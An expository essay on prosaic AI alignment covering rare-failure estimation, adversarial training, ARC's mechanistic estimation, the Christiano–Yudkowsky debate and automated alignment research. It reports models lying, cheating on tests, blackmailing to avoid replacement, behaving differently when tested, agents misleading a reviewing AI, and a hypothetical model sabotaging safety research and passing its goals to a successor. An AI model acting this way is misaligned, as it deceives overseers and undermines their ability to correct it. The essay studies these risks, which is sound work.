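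Good evidence supports including instructions and starting weights in the description, but the case for including the order of the data is weaker. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding instruction fell to 0.41%, compared with 22.3% when they trained on a mixture. But the amounts of data also differed, so this isn't a clean test of order.

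The three-part description therefore doesn't need a fourth part, but it has to be more specific than people often make it. "A transformer trained by reinforcement learning to pass tests" is enough for the limit test, which depends only on what would score highest, but not for predicting how the model will behave outside its tests. Frequent retraining makes up for much of this limitation in Christiano's low-stakes setting, but where one mistake could be a disaster, the developer has to know in advance what the model will do.

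Even a complete record of training doesn't provide that knowledge. Someone with the full training details for the model trained on poisoned fish dishes could build it again, but they would still have to think of asking it about a fishing trip to find out how it answers.

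## Rare catastrophic failures and the case for looking inside the model

If testers ask enough questions at random, one of them will eventually mention a fishing trip, even if nobody thought of it in advance. But this can take a huge number of questions. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers try it on n independent cases drawn from the same distribution as real use. The chance that they see no failures is

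(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

If a model fails each independent test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

A million clean tests bound the failure rate at three in a million, so a system used a billion times could still fail up to 3,000 times. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. If judging each one carefully costs $2, the judging alone would cost $6 billion. People could tolerate a few thousand scattered errors in Christiano's low-stakes setting, but not in a setting where a single error can do irreversible harm.

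The tests also don't show how far below the bound the true rate lies. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if failures have probability p, a sample much smaller than 1/p will almost always contain none. The sample therefore looks the same whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The bound also no longer holds if deployment differs from testing. Suppose one test question in 100,000 mentions a fishing trip, and the model gives harmful answers to 8.7% of those questions and to no others. Its overall failure rate is then below one in a million, and a million tests have about a 42% chance of finding no failures. If a fishing website adopts the model and every user mentions a fishing trip, the failure rate is 8.7%, or 100,000 times as high. The problem is worse if the model can detect when people are testing it, because it could then pass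 every test and have any failure rate in deployment.

### Three techniques for the worst case

In 2018 Christiano wrote that the difficulty of guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons prosaic alignment might be impossible. He wanted to rule out malign failures, where a model competently pursues something unintended, but thought that preventing every error was neither possible nor necessary. He saw some hope in adversarial training, verification and transparency.

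In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs that make the model fail badly, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. The adversary only needs to run the model and see its outputs, although access to the weights can speed up the search.

The adversary may miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more. Once deployed, the model will encounter far more situations than any training process can test, so it will fail in ways that the adversary didn't find. Christiano suggested making the adversary's job easier, for example by letting it change some of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. Developers would have to limit those changes, since an adversary with complete control could make any model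 fail.

Verification aims to prove that no input leads to a catastrophe. It requires access to the model's weights, because no number of test runs can prove a claim about every input, and it requires a formal definition of a catastrophe.

Suppose a model's output is max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0), where a and b are inputs between 0 and 1. The output is the distance between a and b, so it never exceeds 1. A simple verifier bounds each term separately at 1, which gives a bound of 2 on the output. That bound allows for an impossible attack that makes both terms large at once. Treating the terms separately keeps the proof short, but if a catastrophe is any output above 1.5, the verifier can't certify the model even though it is safe. Large networks have billions of such terms. Christiano thought verification might still work if developers trained the model to make the proof easier and to satisfy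 the requirement with room to spare.

The formal definition looked to Christiano like the harder problem. One of his suggestions was to use a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the definition, and to verify that the fast model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. A reader commenting on his essay objected that a proof might require far more queries to the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that it need not if avoiding catastrophe is easy compared with the task the model is learning.

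Transparency means looking at what a model computes while it trains, which requires access to its internal activity as well as its weights. Christiano expected this to work better for malign failures than for stupid ones, because training can't make a part of the network competent if that part never does anything on the training data. A malign failure takes competence, so it has to use parts that were active in training. Researchers can look for it in those parts instead of considering every possible input.

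He also warned against repeatedly using transparency to correct a model. Each round removes the failures researchers can recognise, and may leave only the ones they can't. He thought that researchers who saw a potential catastrophe and weren't fully confident in their methods should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Christiano thought all three techniques would be much more likely to work with an overseer smarter than the model, which he hoped amplification could provide. In adversarial training, such an overseer would be better at inventing attacks and at recognising a catastrophic output that looks harmless. In verification, a trusted model of one person could be the starting point for a trusted model of the amplified overseer, and therefore for the formal definition. The stronger overseer may matter most for transparency, because understanding what a model is thinking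 probably takes someone much smarter than the model.

The reader who questioned verification also doubted that adversarial training could ever provide a guarantee. A well-informed enough adversary might find every kind of failure, but the developer would still need a strong argument that it had.

### Redwood's story filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, in which no character was to be injured. One language model suggested sentences, and a second, the classifier, scored how likely each was to contain an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

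The task was harmless and simple enough for ordinary people to judge, so the researchers had a fairly reliable overseer. They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury. They then added material from three kinds of attack:

- 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand to fool the classifier
- 12,514 paraphrases of such snippets, which the language model GPT-3 produced
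- 4,904 snippets that contractors rewrote with the help of a tool

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. It used the classifier's gradients to find those words, so this attack already relied on some access to the model's internals.

Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. An attacker could still fool the final classifier by working about twice as long. When the researchers attacked the classifiers themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they tried different tricks.

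The classifiers Ziegler and colleagues trained were so reliable on ordinary stories that even 100,033 fresh labelled snippets were too few to rank them. Of those snippets, 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447, and one intermediate version missed three.

Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The system rejected any snippet that the classifier estimated had more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This threw out roughly a quarter of the harmless snippets, but readers liked the resulting stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. Losing harmless snippets did little damage because a story can continue in many ways, but a filter that rejected a quarter of the correct steps in a long engineering task might make the system useless.

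### Extrapolating from near misses

Developers can learn more from the same tests if they measure how close each one came to a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a query ten times in a row may still produce the harmful behaviour once in a thousand attempts.

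The greatest danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n divides it by roughly the same factor. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes this pattern a straight line when plotted against ln n. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores from the tests and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

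Suppose the tests suggest that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability Q of at least 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.8%. At these thresholds −ln Q is about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in queries halves −ln Q. If the pattern continues, −ln Q is about 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 14% and 37%. Nobody has seen such a query yet, but the developer can expect one in a large deployment.

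The researchers tried this on Claude models of the time, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Over all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

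Risk can also build up without any especially dangerous query. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The same forecasts can help estimate this total risk.

Jones and colleagues can go beyond the 3/n bound because they assume that the pattern among the highest scores continues. They tested this assumption for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, but only with queries from the same distribution. The assumption seems least safe for a model that behaves well until it sees some sign that testing is over. Its elicitation probability could be practically zero for every test query and close to one for a query with the sign, and the developer couldn't tell this from the ten highest scores.

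### Using the model's internal activity

Wu and Hilton, then both at ARC, studied methods that can use a model's internals. They tested how well these methods could estimate the probability that a small language model, with one, two or four layers, would choose a particular next token when given random text of a certain type. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each method only 65,536.

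Importance sampling draws the inputs most likely to cause the rare output more often than they would normally occur, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. If a type of input normally turns up once in a billion draws and the method draws it one time in ten, each occurrence counts for 10⁻⁸ of an ordinary draw. Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these tests, but it has to find inputs that cause the output, which is also the difficulty with adversarial training.

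Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would reach the region where the rare output appears, so it doesn't need an example of the failure. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each recorded state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

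*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the recombination method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, while importance sampling often fails to find a single example and returns zero. The paper's alternative works towards the rare region in stages, for example estimating a probability of one in 100 million as eight successive steps of one in ten. It beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer.

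### Estimating behaviour from the weights

All these methods run sample inputs through the model. ARC wants to estimate catastrophic behaviour from the weights instead. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either for the whole model or for any of its components. ARC uses this as a rule of thumb and has no formal definition.

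The 2026 overview of the programme illustrates the idea with prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. So λ(6) is +1, because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(8) is −1, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the integers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

Sampling picks m of these numbers at random, adds up their values of λ, and multiplies the sum by 1/m. The mechanistic estimate starts at zero, because there is no obvious reason for even counts to be more common than odd ones across the whole range. There is also no obvious reason why knowing λ at one number should help predict it at another. Evaluating λ at m numbers therefore determines only those m terms of the average, so the mechanistic estimator multiplies their sum by 1/2³⁰.

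Suppose someone evaluates 1,000 numbers and gets +1 for 520 and −1 for 480, for a sum of 40. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

The mechanistic estimate is much worse than the sampling estimate if the starting argument is wrong. If λ were +1 for every number, 1,000 evaluations would give a sampling estimate of exactly 1, while the mechanistic estimate would still be below one in a million. ARC answers that such a striking pattern must have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. Until it has that advice, the estimator must not treat the 1,000 matching values as evidence about the rest.

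This seems perverse for prime numbers, but it makes more sense for a model that training may have optimised to fool people. ARC wants an explanation of why such a model would behave well in cases nobody has checked.

For a simple enough network, we can calculate the average output from the weights without running the network. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results to get z, and outputs max(z, 0). If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, z also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating it by running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

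### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is always possible. In brief, its Matching Sampling Principle holds that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a fuller version. For every architecture M there is an estimator, and for every setting of M's weights there is an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves. Given the weights, the explanation and an error tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

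1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the model on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

Sampling meets the second condition with 1/ε² runs. At ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to be as accurate as an average of 10,000 runs and take about as long. An explanation that just contained the right answer would defeat the purpose, so the full version requires a single explanation to work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the model.

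An estimator that only matched sampling wouldn't help much with one-in-a-billion events. But ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling even on networks with no useful structure would easily beat it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing a single case would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each condition from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸.

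The best evidence so far comes from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks where each layer feeds the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-neuron calculation to whole networks. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the averages and correlations at each layer in turn, along with higher-order statistics that measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that they would outperform it in wider networks.

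The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, roughly one in 570,000, with a typical error of less than 30%. It used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually include no cases of the event.

However, these networks had random weights, and Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks. They also used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another one, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. Their work shows that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate a network's behaviour, but it doesn't yet tell us much about trained language models.

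### Why ARC wants to watch training

A finished model may be impossible to analyse even for someone who has all its weights. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble any program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than the program's inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights could hide a dangerous procedure in the same way, inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the model would.

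ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it to the weights. *Competing with sampling* describes a second program that runs alongside training, receives the same data and random choices, and builds up the explanation as the model learns. The program may take about as long as training does, which would double the computation required. ARC considers that a small increase if it avoids catastrophe. It is still more than Christiano's standard of competitiveness allows, although developers would need the extra computation only during training and could then use the ordinary network.

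Watching training might also solve the problem of a model that knows more than its overseer. Suppose the model discovers a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. Someone who sees only the finished proposal may not realise it's dangerous. If the explanation includes every fact the model learned, the estimator can take the damage into account. The estimator would then do part of the job Christiano wanted an amplified human to do. Nobody would have to understand the explanation, which could be as long and unreadable as the network itself.

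### What the programme still lacks

The overview, whose author doesn't speak for all of ARC, says that ARC has no full account of how to find structure in a trained network, write it down and give it to an estimator. The current guess is that explanations will be some kind of compressed description of the weights. ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the overview says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

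Another limitation is that the estimators work with inputs that follow a known mathematical distribution, and nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot. One can learn how often they want help with homework only by counting. The author thinks relying on counts is acceptable because nature, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. That is less true of users who write prompts to break the model. ARC has spent very little time on this problem, though it now sees a series of well-defined questions to work on.

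The programme also needs a precise definition of catastrophe, because an estimate of how often a model causes one is only as good as that definition. Christiano found the same problem with verification. The author considers defining catastrophe the most neglected part of the agenda.

ARC would also like to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reason, for example because someone tampered with the cameras. That might deal with both deception and reward hacking, but the author can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

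### Using the weights without relying on the architecture

A method that looks inside a model doesn't have to depend on how the model is built. ARC's estimator would read every weight, but the Matching Sampling Principle covers all architectures. Chain-of-thought monitoring does depend on the architecture, even though it reads only the text that a model writes, because it can stop working if a developer adds looped layers.

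The one-neuron example shows how this is possible. If the weights are 6 and 8 instead of 3 and 4, z has a standard deviation of 10 and the average output doubles. If the neuron outputs z² instead of max(z, 0), the average with the original weights is 25. In each case the procedure is to work out the distribution of z and then average the output over it. The person doing the calculation has to know the weights and the design, but the method doesn't assume any particular ones.

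The Alignment Research Center uses the word "architecture" very broadly. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the word to problems that don't involve neural networks, such as estimating how often random assignments satisfy a set of logical conditions.

For now this generality is mostly a hope. The principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and somebody has to find each one. The method for random MLPs doesn't automatically carry over to transformers, or even to trained MLPs. ARC also expects estimation to be much harder for recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly. The looped layers in GPT-6 Astra reuse weights too, so the looping that makes its reasoning harder to monitor might also make its behaviour harder to estimate.

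In theory, an estimator for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, would provide one for every architecture. Nobody has found one for a universal computer, so a developer who switches to a new architecture may need a new estimator and new evidence that it works.

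## Whether prosaic AI can be aligned without a theory of intelligence

ARC is trying to explain individual trained networks. Researchers at MIRI long wanted an explanation of intelligence itself and thought that alignment depended on it. In their view, a system found by brute search, which includes gradient descent, probably can't be aligned, because its builders don't know why it reasons as it does. Christiano thought researchers should try to align the systems that such searches produce.

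By 2017, people in the field described this as a dispute about "messy" and "principled" AI. Messy AI is whatever system a search finds, while principled AI follows from a theory its builders understand, as good statistical methods follow from probability theory. The two sides disagreed about which research would help, but both accepted that a very intelligent system can have a silly goal, that most goals give it reasons to gain resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one failure tends to lead to another.

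### Messy and principled AI

Minimax, a standard algorithm for two-player games, is a small example of what MIRI wanted. Suppose a program has two possible moves. After the first move, the opponent can leave it with a score of 3 or 8, and after the second, with 5 or 6. The opponent will choose the lower score, so the moves are worth 3 and 5, and the program makes the second. Anyone who follows the calculation knows why the program chose that move and can work out what it would do in a new position. A network that has learned to make the same moves may be doing this calculation, or a different one that gives the same moves only in positions like those it was trained on.

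MIRI's researchers hoped to find an algorithm like this for thinking in general. They argued that subjects that look confusing often turn out to rest on simple principles, and that machine learning lets people put off finding them. One of their examples was how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. A network trained to guess which claims are true may guess well, but its developer still won't know what principles should govern those probabilities.

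Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, as biology is. Attempts to write down how people think had often failed to produce the most capable AI, while deep learning had succeeded by letting systems learn the rules for themselves. He also doubted that the theoretical questions MIRI focused on were part of the alignment problem. For example, people don't seem to have a worked-out theory of rational decision, so an AI might help them with what they want now without one.

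The evidence since then favours Christiano on capability, because search produced all the leading systems of 2026. But MIRI claimed that messy systems would be hard to align, and the success of these systems at other things is not evidence against that.

The two sides came closest to agreement about questions whose answers nobody can check. Training can use a score that someone can work out in a couple of weeks, but many important questions have no such score. Yet astronomers draw sound conclusions about galaxies that nobody can visit, so some simple rules of reasoning must carry over from questions people can check to ones they can't. A brute-force search might find a system that has learned those rules but has the wrong goals. Christiano mostly agreed that foundational theory could help here, although he would have approached it differently.

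### What a negative result would be worth

Christiano worked on the assumption that almost every technical problem either has a solution or is intractable for a reason people can find. Learning from examples has an obstacle of this kind, because training data can't determine what a model does with inputs unlike the training examples.

He therefore wanted researchers to alternate between trying obvious solutions and looking for reasons why whole classes of solutions must fail. For every technique that makes unaligned AI competent, they should either build an aligned system that works for the same reason or find out what prevents it. Someone who claims that no solution exists has to rule out every possible approach, and Christiano knew of no clear obstacle that did so. He thought finding strong evidence of such an obstacle would be valuable. Researchers would learn which requirements to relax,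 and developers and governments would have a strong reason to coordinate, since aligned AI couldn't then keep up with unaligned AI in open competition.

Christiano wanted a method that could align whatever capabilities other researchers come up with, so it would have to work in every case. If ten techniques matter and a method has an independent 90% chance of working for each, it has only about a 35% chance of working for all ten. Requiring success in every case makes the goal ambitious, but it should also make a failure informative, because researchers would know which technique the method could not align.

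A more damaging reply is that the search may never produce a clear answer. Efficient aligned AI is almost certainly possible, so nobody is likely to prove that it isn't. People might still fail to build it in time because of many separate extra tasks, such as writing and maintaining a more complicated system, protecting its human overseers from attack, and making sure each new version keeps the aims of the last. If ten such tasks each multiply the total resources needed by 1.26, the aligned system needs about ten times as much as its rival. None of the ten would look like a fundamental obstacle, yet Christiano himself considered a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless.

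The rejoinder is probably right about proofs, but a measured cost can partly substitute for one. If several good teams spend years trying to align a known kind of system, and their results all cost three times as much as the unaligned version, a government can act on that figure. This evidence would be easier to dispute than a proof, however, because a developer can always claim that the next team will do better. It would also come late, after people had built the systems in question.

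### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case against a particular prosaic proposal in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. His first objection was that a group of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. Thousands of honest people who each work for one day, passing notes according to rules, could together carry out a calculation that none of them understands. Their honesty would not affect how anyone used the result, because none of them could tell what it was for.

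Christiano agreed that alignment doesn't automatically pass from the parts to the whole. He said misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them without introducing any. Whether this works depends on how far people can divide up hard thinking. Yudkowsky imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and could learn algebra by the evening. He didn't see how any number of them, each working for one day, could invent an advanced training method that relies on calculus, unless they were mechanically running a program they didn't understand. Christiano thought that experiments could settle the matter. The toy experiments he published that year didn't settle it, because a hand-written algorithm broke up the questions.

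Yudkowsky's second objection was that it's easier to check that an output does X than to check that it does X and nothing else. Anyone can run a program and see that it solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to be sure that the program isn't also using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A careful developer has to solve new problems that a careless one can skip by training only on whether the output does X. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that such difficulties would add up to about two years of extra time.

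He was excited by one possible solution, which was to imitate a trustworthy person exactly, so that the AI would have that person's qualities and no hidden ones of its own. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like a particular master that a scholar can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be superintelligent, and someone would have to make it safe first. A less exact imitation would be easier to build, but it would no longer be guaranteed to have only the person's qualities.

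Christiano also thought exact imitation implausible and didn't rely on it. His approach needed both an overseer smarter than the AI, with some view of the AI's thinking, and training that prevents the worst failures. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Nobody has yet shown that either is impossible, but nobody has a method that reliably provides both for a superhuman system.

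Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued that year about what gradient descent produces. Yudkowsky said that training for X gives a model that mostly does X, with odd exceptions on inputs that look ordinary, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these exceptions. He argued that a system powerful enough to search for unusual plans would find them. Christiano replied that developers can keep training on the strange inputs the system generates, and that the model doesn't have to match the intended function everywhere, as long as it stays well clear of anything irreversible. This margin for error makes the problem easier, but someone still has to show that the model stays within it in untested cases.

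Yudkowsky expected particular trouble with deference, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He compared it to building a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is a prime number, although 51 is 3 × 17. Such a mind could exist, but almost everything else it learned about arithmetic would undermine the belief. In his view, most ways of thinking well undermine deference in the same way. Christiano thought the comparison with breeding animals was better. People who wanted docile animals would select for docility in many situations and check the results, which evolution never did for any trait. He thought even fairly basic methods of this kind had a reasonable chance of working.

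Christiano said that he put the chance that alignment is the sort of task that scales well at more than one in three, and that Yudkowsky put it below 10%. These estimates are closer than the tone of the debate might suggest. Christiano added that even if he were fully persuaded that alignment would take continual extra work, he would still be far from MIRI's public position, because people could organise to do that work.

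Christiano also thought that the problems Yudkowsky raised would affect any alternative. In his view, MIRI's theoretical work would mainly help someone who planned to avoid large-scale machine learning, and that person would have to build general AI before Google did without using it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no MIRI paper could align an advanced AI either, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

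### AI that is grown

Yudkowsky and Soares made MIRI's case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown rather than designed, because developers set up the training but don't choose what it produces. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reconstructs their argument as a claim about superintelligence built with current techniques. The part about alignment has three steps: nobody can specify or inspect the goals that training produces, most goals give a system reasons to seek power, and indifference to people is enough for a powerful system to kill them.

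Both sides accept the second step. Prosaic researchers dispute the first, or at least hope to make progress on it, because "nobody can" might mean only that nobody can yet. If the claim is limited to current techniques, it is easier to defend than a claim that prosaic alignment is impossible, but it also allows for better techniques that are still prosaic.

Soares's other writing supports this narrower reading. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on what he considers the central technical question, which is how to aim a powerful AI at anything at all. He denies that his pessimism comes from the problem being extraordinarily difficult technically. Christiano's demand that a pessimist rule out every approach therefore doesn't fully address Soares's argument, which only requires that probably no adequate approach will be ready in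 time.

Soares discounts success with present models because he expects what he calls the sharp left turn. He predicts that at some point a system's abilities will start to carry over to a very wide range of new problems, but its alignment won't carry over equally well, and that this change will break many of the properties developers were relying on. If so, a long record of good behaviour before the turn would be weak evidence of how the system will behave afterwards.

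### How far present models are evidence

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues the opposite in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He grew nervous early in 2025 because several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied, cheated on tests or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. By the end of the year he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

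His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI invents situations meant to tempt the model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Simple remedies worked well. After Anthropic added some training data and prompts aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Anthropic also found and removed a data set that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice it was being tested, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

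Leike calls the audits very imperfect, though he considers them the best measure available. A model can evidently become much better behaved in audits and keep misbehaving elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, still tried to cheat in most of its attempts at the MirrorCode tasks.

He accepts that alignment has so far been "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on overseeing difficult tasks with no clear right answer, although much of its oversight research focused on them.

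Hubinger, who according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, starts from almost the same evidence and is much more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says current models are pretty well aligned, and that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. He then divides the danger of models learning the wrong goals into three, with the chances of catastrophe he gave at the start of 2024:

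| Source of the wrong goals | Chance of catastrophe (early 2024) | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | It looks less likely, and he now says 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but in forms that were easy to detect |
| Long-term tasks train the model to pursue goals of its own | 20–25% | Developers have done little of this training so far |

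The first row is a success for the prosaic side, since years of scaling could have shown otherwise. But Hubinger had never seen much danger there. He saw most of it in the third row, which covers training that rewards success over long periods in the real world. For instance, an AI that learns to run a business for profit earns more if it gathers resources, gains influence and avoids being shut down.

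A common reply is that this worry is based on an older picture of AI. Language models learned to think from human writing, and so far they have been far more like people than like ruthless maximisers. If their training also teaches them to accept correction, they may keep accepting it. Hubinger agrees that this describes current models and is the main hope for later ones. He doubts that it will last through extensive training on tasks where a model can score well only by seeking resources and influence.

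This disagreement is easier to test than the one in 2018, because developers can train small models on long tasks and see whether they develop hidden goals. Hubinger wants to do this with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can study the problem. Finding a hidden goal would show that the danger is real, but not finding one would be weaker evidence of safety, because the small model may not be capable enough to develop one.

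### Letting AI do the research

Both Leike and Hubinger want AI to do much of the remaining work. Like Carlsmith, Leike argues that researchers don't have to align the most powerful systems themselves. They need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. He argues that they will be able to follow its work because alignment is their own field.

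The best test of this so far comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model on one processor, and compared its score with those of the other agents. The best methods reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had not seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

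For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150, which gave the agents more chances to score well by luck. The check on general ability could also miss a fall of around ten percentage points, and measured scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

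Another part of the study is more relevant to the dispute because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. The experiment therefore supports the idea that each generation can help align the next when the difference in ability is small, but it didn't test larger differences.

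Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

People already knew how to measure all ten failures, and another version of the study has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It adds that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

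*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research isn't like this, because people can't reliably tell good results from bad ones. Developers would then have to hope that agents trained on easier research also do well on harder research, or find a way to break the harder research into parts people can judge. The second option is amplification again, and it depends on the same unsettled question of whether difficult thinking can be divided up.

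Mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed when every researcher is a copy of the same model. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a subtle flaw in a paper. Three independent reviewers would all miss it one time in a thousand, while three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it one time in ten. In the main experiments, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, ran the audits and judged the results. That is acceptable when objective tests decide most of the outcome, but it would be much riskier when judging whether a theory of alignment was sound.

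### Whether failures will be visible in time

Optimists often compare alignment with ordinary engineering, where people learn from failures such as collapsed bridges. They argue that no single new model is likely to be so far ahead that it can take over the world, so developers should get many chances to learn. Hubinger agrees that no single model is likely to be that far ahead, but he worries about one that quietly sabotages safety research, because people will probably use it to build its successor. If it can pass its own goals to its successor, it never needs the power to take over, and the failure would happen years before anyone saw the damage.

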